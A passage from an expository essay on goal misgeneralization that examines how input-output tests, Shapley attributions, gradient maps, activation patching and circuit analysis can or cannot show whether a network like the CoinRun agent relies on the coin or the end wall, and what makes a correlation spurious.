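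Rules raise the same difficulty. Suppose a robot must never enter a certain room, but entering once would let it lock the door and prevent five later entries by other robots. A robot that minimizes total entries would go in, while one that follows the rule would stay out. If no training situation involves such a tradeoff, both goals produce the same behaviour in training, and training may produce either robot. But both goals concern the same variable, entries into the room, so there is no separate proxy that a common cause could correlate with the target.

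## Can input-output tests say which feature a network uses?

The most direct way to test the claim that the CoinRun agent uses the wall, not the coin, is to show the network different screens and record only its outputs. The agent has no memory, so each screen fixes the probabilities of its next action, and we can treat the trained network as a function f from screens to outputs.

### Two features that always agree

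Suppose the input has only two features, x1 and x2, and each is +1 or −1. In training they are always equal, both values are equally common, and the correct output is the value they share. If the network's output must also be +1 or −1, exactly four functions fit the training data perfectly:

| x1 | x2 | Occurs in training? | f = x1 | f = x2 | f = min(x1, x2) | f = max(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
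| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | No | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

No test on training inputs can distinguish f = x1 from f = x2. But a network that computes f = x1 would output 1 for the input (1, −1), even if it never receives that input. So there is a fact about which of the four functions the network computes, even though we can't determine it from the network's behaviour in training.

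### Shapley values

Attribution methods assign each feature a number for its contribution to an output. Many use the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a cost or gain among the people who share it.

Suppose a taxi would cost Ann £10 alone and Bob £16 alone, and costs £20 if they share it. If we count Ann first, she adds £10 and Bob adds the other £10. If we count Bob first, he adds £16 and Ann adds £4. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, so Ann pays £7 and Bob pays £13. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

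- The shares add up to the total.
- People who always add the same amount pay the same.
- Someone who never adds anything pays nothing.
- When two bills are combined, each person's share is the sum of their shares of the separate bills.

For a network, the features take the place of the passengers. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. With two features:

share of x1 = ½ [v(x1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(x1, x2) − v(x2)]

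A network cannot run with a feature missing, so someone must decide what to put in its place. A conditional value averages f over the training inputs that match the features that are present. An interventional value sets the features that are present and draws the others from their usual distribution, whatever the first ones are. For f = x1 and the input (1, 1), the results are:

| | Conditional | Interventional |
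|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x1) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2) | 1 | 0 |
| v(x1, x2) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x1 | ½ | 1 |
| Share of x2 | ½ | 0 |

The two methods differ only in v(x2). Whenever x2 is 1 in training, x1 is 1 too, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional calculation holds x2 at 1 while x1 takes both values, which gives an average of 0. This requires the network's output on (−1, 1), and finding v(x1) requires its output on (1, −1), but neither input occurs in training.

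Conditional values are ½ for each feature under all four functions in the first table, because they depend only on inputs where the functions agree. Interventional values distinguish f = x1 from f = x2, but they are ½ for each feature under both the minimum and the maximum. Those two functions produce opposite outputs whenever the features differ, so even interventional values can fail to show the difference that matters most in a new setting.

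### Which values should we use?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional values. They criticize the definition behind SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values. SHAP's creators defined the values conditionally but used interventional averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the interventional averages should be the definition, and they wanted to stop others from trying to improve the software by following the conditional definition more closely.

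Their argument rests on the same distinction as the barometer example. Seeing that x2 is 1 tells us that x1 is 1, just as a low reading tells us to expect a storm, but setting x2 to 1 does nothing to the output. (Their own version of the example codes the features as 0 and 1, so the conditional shares are ¼ each.)

Janzing and colleagues also distinguish an object's features in the world from the numbers the network receives as input. In CoinRun, if the program places the coin beside the wall, moving the wall in the program moves the coin too, so even a network that uses only the coin would respond. Changing only the wall's pixels would not affect that network. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the program relates the coin and the wall, so we can calculate interventional values without knowing the program's causal graph.

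Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees and shows how much credit an unused feature can get. If f = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is ρ, the conditional share of x2 at (1, 1) is ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.5, x2 gets a quarter of the credit even though the network does not use it.

Rozenfeld also explains where the shares of ½ come from. Some versions of the Shapley value account for causal relations between features. If x1 caused x2, these versions would give all the credit to x1. If x2 caused x1, they would give it all to x2, because changing x2 would change x1 and therefore the output. The conditional shares are the average of these two answers, as if each feature caused the other.

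The main argument for conditional values is that interventional ones depend on inputs that may be impossible. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Varying these independently creates licensed drivers under 16. The model was never trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be accidents of how it extrapolates. Some researchers therefore prefer conditional values. Others would choose according to purpose, using interventional values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data.

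The objection is weaker for goal misgeneralization, because a coin far from the end wall is possible even though it is absent from training, and we want to explain how the network extrapolates to it. The objection is stronger against interventions that treat every pixel as a separate feature. These would produce screens with fragments of coins and walls, and a network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it would respond to a whole coin in a new place.

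### More than one Shapley value

The methods disagree even though only one rule meets Shapley's conditions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that the conditions apply to v, and the uniqueness result does not help in choosing v. A feature that f ignores can still affect a conditional v, so a method can give it credit without breaking any of the conditions.

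They saw this in a linear model that predicted diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model did not use seven of the features, but conditional values gave all seven some credit. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical shares. The noise left no two patients with exactly the same value for any feature, so fixing any one feature identified a single patient, and whichever feature came first in the order got all the credit.

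Sundararajan and Najmi favour Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with their values in a chosen comparison input, the baseline. It gave the seven unused features no credit. However, the credit each feature gets depends on the baseline. For f = x1 at (1, 1), a baseline of (−1, −1) gives x1 a credit of 2 and x2 a credit of 0. A baseline of (1, −1) gives both features 0, because x1, and therefore the output, is the same in both inputs.

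Even with the same baseline, two reasonable methods can give different results. Integrated Gradients moves all the features gradually from the baseline to the input and adds up their effects along the way. For the function (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), it attributes 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of conditions.

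*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), traces such disagreements to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which input or distribution to compare with
- which path to follow between the two inputs
- which nearby inputs to test
- what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through a network

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes little sense. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

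This is a good reason to distrust a single ranking of features, but the network's behaviour is still definite. Each of the four functions in the first table has a definite output for each of the four inputs. The methods differ in how they summarize those outputs as one number per feature.

### Rankings across retrained networks

A theorem from 2026 may seem to show that the question has no answer at all. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance and define three properties:

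- A ranking is faithful to a network if it puts x1 above x2 whenever x1 has the larger attribution in that network, and likewise for every other pair.
- It is stable if it is the same for every network that the training process might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

They prove that no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if training can produce one network in which x1 has the larger attribution and another in which x2 does. For example, training might produce one network that computes f = x1 and another that computes f = x2. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say x1. If the ranking is stable, it also puts x1 first for the network that computes f = x2. But a ranking that is faithful to that network must put x2 first.

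Caraker and colleagues also measured how often retraining a model changes its feature rankings. Most of their models were boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time.

| Data and models | Result |
|---|---|
| 77 public datasets, 20 boosted-tree models each | 68% of datasets had at least one unstable correlated pair |
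| Breast cancer data, boosted trees | 37% of all pairs were unstable |
| Breast cancer data, neural networks | 87% of all pairs were unstable |
| One pair in the breast cancer data with a correlation of 0.98, boosted trees | The order flipped 48% of the time |

Retraining explains only part of this instability. In the main breast cancer experiment, each model also had its own test data, and using the same test data for every model cut the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. For the neural networks, the researchers explained one unchanged network 20 times with different random samples, and 11% of pairs were unstable from sampling alone. That is far below 87%, so most of the instability came from real differences between the networks.

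The theorem still allows a definite answer for a single network. A network that computes f = x1 ignores x2, regardless of what another training run would produce. A ranking can also be stable if it allows ties or averages over many networks, but an average describes the typical result of training and may not fit the network someone deploys. For the pair with a correlation of 0.98, averages over 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time.

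Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable, either. In data on 32,581 loans, the researchers found no unstable pairs, although a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. The ranking of those two features was stable because age had much more influence on the models.

The flip rate is near one half only if the learner treats the two features alike. The feature-strength scores from the maze and text experiments suggest that learners often have a clear preference, and CoinRun agents with different seeds all ran to the end of the level. One exception is enough for the theorem, such as the one competent agent among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 that strongly preferred colour to shape. A fixed ranking with shape above colour would be unfaithful to that agent but could still be a useful guide to the others.

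### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much a network's output changes per unit of change in that pixel, when the change is very small. Langosco and colleagues made such maps for the CoinRun critic and found that its output was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

They averaged the gradients over the colour channels, scaled each map by its largest value and blurred it. They relied only on the size of each effect because its direction was often hard to interpret. For example, dangerous saws sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate of future reward. The maps describe the critic's estimate, so they are not evidence about what the actor used to choose its moves.

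Gradients also describe only tiny changes, and removing a coin is a large one. Suppose now that x1 and x2 can take any value, and compare three invented functions at (1, 1):

| Function | Gradient for x1 | Gradient for x2 | Change in output if x1 becomes −1 | Change in output if x2 becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| tanh(10 × x1) | Almost 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| x1 + 0.01 × sin(1000 × x2) | 1 | 5.6 | −2 | −0.02 |

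The second function depends entirely on x1, but it is so flat near 1 that its gradient there is almost zero. The third has tiny, steep ripples in x2, so a gradient map would highlight x2 even though reversing it barely changes the output. If a gradient map highlights a wall, that is therefore a reason to test what happens when the wall is removed, but the map cannot replace that test.

### What a claim about use needs to specify

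"The network uses x1" is a well-defined claim about how an output responds to a change in the inputs once someone specifies the output, the starting inputs, what they change and what they leave unchanged. Langosco and colleagues came close to this standard when they compared the critic's estimates for screens with and without a visible coin at each stage of a level.

The effect of changing a feature can depend on the starting input. If f = min(x1, x2), changing only x1 reverses the output at (1, 1) but has no effect at (−1, −1). Both results are correct, but neither alone shows whether the network uses x1 in general.

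With two features, we can test every input. A CoinRun screen has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers, so experimenters can test only a tiny fraction of possible screens. Their conclusions apply to the kinds of screen and change they tried. A network may respond to one change, such as erasing a coin, but not to another, such as moving it or painting it grey.

This is enough to give the confounding account a definite meaning in some cases. For the critic, "reliance on the wall" can mean that its estimate rises near the end wall whether or not a coin is there, and falls if someone erases the wall and leaves the coin. The experiments with the critic support the first part, but testing the second would require editing the wall out of the same screens.

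The account fits the actor less well, because "move right" does not correspond to a variable on the screen. Input-output tests could show that a policy that just moves right responds to neither the coin nor the wall, but they would not identify a wrong variable that it relies on instead.

Functions like the minimum are also a problem. Suppose a critic gives a high estimate only when it sees both the coin and the wall. Erasing either one would lower its estimate, so the critic would seem to rely on whichever was erased. But it would not have learned one variable in place of the other. To describe it correctly, the confounding account would have to list the critic's responses to each way of separating the coin from the wall.

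## Can the network's internals say which feature it uses?

Input-output tests cover only the screens that someone tries, but researchers can also read and change the numbers that a trained network computes at each step. In the game agents, the screen passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. If some activations tracked the coin and others tracked the wall, researchers might be able to find out which of them affected the agent's choices.

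### Reading, copying and matching

Probes, the simple classifiers from the text experiments, show what information a network's activations contain. But even if a probe can predict the coin's location from the activations, later layers may not use that information.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to test whether the network uses a feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They store one component's activations from that run, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

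Causal abstraction applies the consistency test for summary models to a network. Researchers propose a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable and map that variable to specific activations in the network. They then copy those activations from one run into another and count how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Copying activations does not by itself overcome a perfect correlation. Suppose one algorithm for the CoinRun critic stores whether a coin is in view, and another stores whether the end wall is. Each gives a high estimate if the answer is yes. The table shows what they predict when someone copies the stored variable from a second screen:

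| Second screen | Coin algorithm | Wall algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low |
| Coin without wall | High | Low |
| Wall without coin | Low | High |

Training levels provide only the first two kinds of screen, so activations that pass this test for one algorithm also pass it for the other. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers still need screens that separate the coin from the wall.

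### A mouse with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used such inputs in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese placed randomly in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the mouse had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

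The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, a few steps from the decision point, or close to that point in a straight line. The straight-line distance should not matter to a mouse that takes the walls into account. But leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, so the evidence that it mattered is modest.

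About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the screen. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affected the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

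A broader test gave a weaker result. The table shows the average change in the mouse's move probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Even when the cheese was in the same place, replacing the cheese channels had a larger effect than replacing other channels. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels that have large effects in general.

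They could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one point in a cheese channel to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 cheese channels. At 0.647 per move, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, so their control was partial. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

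The evidence about the corner is less detailed. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the open path reached further into the corner. Adding the corner vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

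The network therefore responds to both the cheese and the corner. We can ask which had more influence on a particular decision, but there is no single answer for the network as a whole. The agent reached the cheese in most of the test mazes, so it would be wrong to say that it learned the corner instead of the cheese.

This is a favourable case because the cheese moved a little during training and was not perfectly correlated with the corner. The agents trained with cheese only in the corner square, or in the 2-by-2 region around it, did not pursue cheese elsewhere. The study of channels did not cover those agents, so they may have cheese channels that barely affect their moves, or none.

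### A coin detector in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had earlier examined a network trained on the original version of CoinRun. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found patterns of activation that responded to coins, long walls, enemies and saws. To test whether the network used these patterns, they edited its weights to remove the signal from the one that responded to saws. The agent then failed because of saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. But when they made saws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect saws.

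They did not report the same edit for coins. In one case, however, a yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, and the network misidentified it as a coin. The critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step. Coins may therefore have had some influence on this critic, whereas Langosco and colleagues found no discernible influence on theirs.

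Hilton and colleagues also noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate needs to rise by 2 points there, the network can divide the increase between the two objects in many ways. The first two columns of numbers below use their examples, and the third adds another.

| In view | Equal credit | Coin good, wall bad | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 | +2 |
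| Coin without wall | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Wall without coin | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Researchers could learn something from the internals here that they cannot learn from behaviour in training. The coin and the wall occupy different parts of the screen, so researchers can tell their detectors apart without moving the coin. If the critic adds the two signals, researchers can predict the last two rows from the weights on them. That prediction fails if the critic combines the signals differently, for example by responding only when both are present, so researchers still have to check it on levels with the coin elsewhere.

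Narrow training may also make a network harder to interpret. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features they examined to be interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The ratings were subjective. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces interpretable features, but call this explanation "highly unproven". If they are right, the networks whose training varied least will be the hardest to interpret, and these are also the most likely to have learned a proxy.

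### When a patch works for the wrong reason

A patch can change a network's output in the expected way without revealing how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units. The first equals x but has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third equals x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third.

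| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the first and second units together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch copies only the sum of the first two units from the other run. That sum is 5, and the patch divides the increase equally between the two units. This switches on the second unit, which the network never uses, and the output changes as it would if the patch had changed the place where the network stores x.

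Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to". They searched one layer's activations for a single direction that carried information about the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

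The method worked better in the same model's residual stream, the channel through which layers pass on their results. Intervening on one direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually switched to the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that was irrelevant to the components reading the signal lowered the effect only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in places that all the information must pass through, and checking how other components write and read the signal.

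In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries x. But if one removes the part of that unit's direction that cannot affect the output, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a patch that moves the model halfway to another answer is significant.

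Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot serve as a general rule. But the tiny network never activates its second unit on any input, so an explanation based on that unit would not describe how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if it has almost no effect at the values it takes on a chosen range of inputs. A direction that is dormant in training levels could therefore become active when the coin moves, so researchers need to check its values in the new levels.

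In the maze experiments, setting an activation to 5.5 by hand shows that a channel can steer the mouse, but copying in whole channels of activations from real mazes is better evidence that the channel normally does so.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

In causal abstraction, the result depends on how complicated the map between activations and variables may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, one can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

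- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The match covers only interventions that use values arising from real inputs. It is possible because an unlimited map can itself compute the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and return new activations that produce that answer.

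In experiments, Sutter and colleagues matched algorithms even to networks that had not learned the task. Using flexible non-linear maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a task involving names to language models with random weights. With linear maps, the quality of the match followed the model's performance more closely, although it was sometimes better than that performance.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it had not been fitted to, it did badly, so requiring a map to work on new kinds of input excludes some empty matches. This check is not enough by itself, because other non-linear maps did work on new examples. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly, and they know of no general rule for other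 cases.

Testing the CoinRun critic on levels with the coin elsewhere would rule out any algorithm whose estimates differ from the critic's. Even with an unlimited map, these tests would not determine how the critic calculates its estimates.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed.

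In one such network, 85 circuits gave the right output every time. Each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average. Starting from two candidate algorithms instead, the researchers found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network's units.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

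These counts depend on a lenient standard, under which a circuit qualifies if it can perform the task by itself, whatever the rest of the network normally contributes. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would also require a reason for leaving each part out. They note that having several explanations may not matter if all of them predict and control the behaviour well. For goal misgeneralization, they would have to do so on inputs outside training too, because two circuits that agree on every training level may disagree once the coin moves, and then at most one of them describes what the agent will do.

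Several studies from 2026 found related problems in language models:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of multiple explanations in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.
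- *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that exchanging the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task but also across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that did not work alike.

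The disagreement about setting neurons to zero resembles the problem with Shapley values, where the answer depends on what replaces a missing feature.

### Testing the coin against the wall

These results suggest how researchers could test whether a CoinRun critic relies on the coin or the wall:

1. List the candidate features in advance, including some besides the coin and the wall, such as the height of the platforms.
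2. Choose a simple kind of map, such as a linear one, and fit it on levels where the candidates vary separately.
3. Copy the activations for one feature at a time between such levels, and measure the change in the critic's estimate.
4. Use the results to predict the estimates in other kinds of level, such as ones with two coins or no end wall, and then check the predictions.

The answer would measure each feature's influence in certain kinds of level, and it would depend on which features were on the list.

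A test like this could reveal more than behaviour alone. An agent that detects coins but ignores them may behave exactly like one that cannot detect them, and only the internals would show the difference. That difference might affect how easily further training could teach the agent to collect coins.

The actor is harder to test in this way. If it moves right by default, the cause may be a number in the network that is the same on every screen, so copying it from one run to another would change nothing. Researchers would have to change the number by hand, and they would then need other evidence that the agent's behaviour normally depends on it.

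## Is a correlation spurious in itself or only for a given deployment?

Suppose that careful tests show that the CoinRun critic relies on the end wall. To call this a mistake, we also have to say that the wall's correlation with the reward is spurious. Researchers apply that word to at least three kinds of correlation:

- one in which the feature does not cause the target
- one that breaks down in some range of environments
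- one that the designers do not want the system to use

In the random-coin test, the wall's correlation with the reward fits all three descriptions, so the differences between them are easy to miss.

### Three meanings that come apart

In statistics, "spurious" usually has the causal meaning. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies a version of it to neural networks, where a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. The end wall is spurious in this sense because a character that touches the coin gets 10 points wherever the wall is.

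Suppose that every level the agent plays after training also ends in a coin. The wall still does not cause the reward, but running to the end always gets the agent the coin, so its behavior would not count as goal misgeneralization under the definitions of Langosco and colleagues or Shah and colleagues.

Whether a correlation is spurious can also depend on what the designers wanted. Armstrong and colleagues describe the true goal and the agent's apparent goal as two reward functions. R gives 1 point when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives 1 point when it first reaches the right-hand end. If the designers had wanted R′ and had used the coin only to mark the finish, the same network, trained on the same levels, would be doing what they wanted when it ran past a misplaced coin.

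In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give two examples from outside games. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation between them is stable and useful for prediction. Online comments that mention minority groups are more likely than others to be abusive. That correlation is stable too, but a filter that relies on it will remove innocent comments.

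| Correlation | Does the feature cause the target? | Does the correlation hold in new settings? | Do the designers want the system to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End wall and reward, every level ends in a coin | No | Yes | They have little reason to object |
| End wall and reward, coins moved, coin meant as a finish marker | No | No | Yes |
| Moving right and reward, coins moved | Yes, in the training levels | No | No |
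| Tides and moonlight | No | Yes | Yes, for prediction |
| Mentions of minority groups and abuse | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

The causal meaning and the stability meaning often agree because a change of setting usually alters only a few of the mechanisms in a system. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives this explanation. For example, how often people write about pizza varies more from place to place than what "delicious" means. Correlations that depend on such frequencies are therefore more likely to break down, but this is only a tendency. The tides are one exception, and moving right in CoinRun is an exception of the opposite kind.

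### Stable across which environments?

Bell and Wang found that researchers who define spurious correlations as unstable rarely specify the settings in which a correlation has to hold. They can't require it to hold in every possible setting, because one can always construct a setting where it fails. Even "natural" changes are open to interpretation. For example, an image classifier may work on photographs from another city but not from another continent.

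*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a way to find stable correlations in training data. The method divides the data into several environments and looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in all of them. An animal classifier might then use the animals' shapes and ignore the landscape, if the landscapes differ enough between environments.

This method would not help in CoinRun. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that the method depends on the spurious correlations varying across the training environments. If we grouped the training levels by difficulty, the coin would be next to the wall in every group, so the coin and the wall would look equally stable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case where the method chooses an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. Stability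 in training is therefore evidence of stability elsewhere, but not a guarantee.

A correlation can also break down because the agent improves. In Tree Gridworld, an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learns continually in a world that never resets. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent is so unskilled that chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes skilled, it usually cuts down all the trees and then earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to chop sustainably.

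### A definition with two distributions

A definition from November 2026 makes the deployment explicit. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide a model's input into a core feature and another feature. The other feature is spurious if it meets two conditions:

P_train(target | core, spurious) ≠ P_train(target | core)

P_deploy(target | core, spurious) = P_deploy(target | core)

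In other words, the spurious feature adds information about the target in training but not in deployment.

Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of two algorithms will do better at finding the lowest value of a mathematical function. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect these algorithms, but it does change many of the features that the models use. A model with all 59 features had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect) on the original functions and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model with only the unaffected features scored 0.45 on both.

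The model with all the features is therefore the better choice if deployment will only involve functions like the originals. Adding stretched functions to the training data improved predictions on stretched functions but lowered R² on the originals by up to 0.31.

When the definition is applied to CoinRun, the target is the place where the agent can earn the reward, the core feature is the coin's position, and the suspected spurious feature is the wall's position. In training, the coin's position determines the target, so the wall's position adds no information. The first condition therefore fails, and the wall's position does not count as spurious even though an agent that relies on it does badly in the test. The definition misses every case in which the core feature fully determines the target in training.

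It would apply if the coin were hard to see. Suppose the agent could locate the coin correctly in only 90% of training levels but could always see the wall. The agent could then use the wall to find the reward in the other 10%. In the real game, the wall offers no such advantage.

The random-coin test would not quite fit a definition that dropped the core feature and required only that the wall be informative in training and uninformative in deployment. The wall is still somewhat informative in that test, because the coin is always in front of it. A wall at position 60, for example, rules out a coin at 80.

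Tanaka and colleagues also prove that relying on a spurious feature increases the average squared error in deployment:

error of the model = error after averaging out the spurious feature + variation caused by that feature

The proof uses only the deployment condition, so it applies to CoinRun even though the full definition does not. Suppose the coin and the reward are at 25, the wall is equally often at 60 and 80, and a model predicts that the reward is at the wall. Its squared errors are 1,225 and 3,025, which average 2,125. If we average the model's predictions over the wall's positions, it always predicts 70, and its squared error falls to 2,025. The averaged model no longer relies on the wall, but it still hasn't learned to use the coin.

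### Shortcuts and conflicting pairs

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers define it by failure in new settings, some by the lack of a causal link, and others by how easily tiny, deliberate changes to the input can disrupt it.

Their own definition compares two features, α and β, in a particular model. It takes pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and share the other, and gives each kind of pair a score:

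score = share of pairs with the same output − share of pairs with the same correct label

A low score means the model separates inputs that belong together. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if the pairs that differ only in α have the lower score. Half the difference between the two scores is the shortcut bias, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a simplified CoinRun critic gives a high estimate whenever it sees the wall, although the correct label depends on whether a coin is in view. All four combinations of coin and wall occur equally often.

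| Pairs of screens | Same output | Same correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wall differs | Never | Always | −1 |
| Only the coin differs | Always | Never | 1 |

The wall is a shortcut relative to the coin, with a bias of 1, the largest possible. If the designers had wanted the critic to detect the wall, both scores would be 0 and there would be no shortcut. If we used only screens like those in training, no two screens would differ in only one of the two features, so neither score could be computed. Whether the wall is a shortcut therefore depends on the correct label and the range of inputs as well as on the model.

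Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. The definition is so broad that even a model that makes scattered errors has a shortcut, which need not be anything a person would recognize.

### The debate about language

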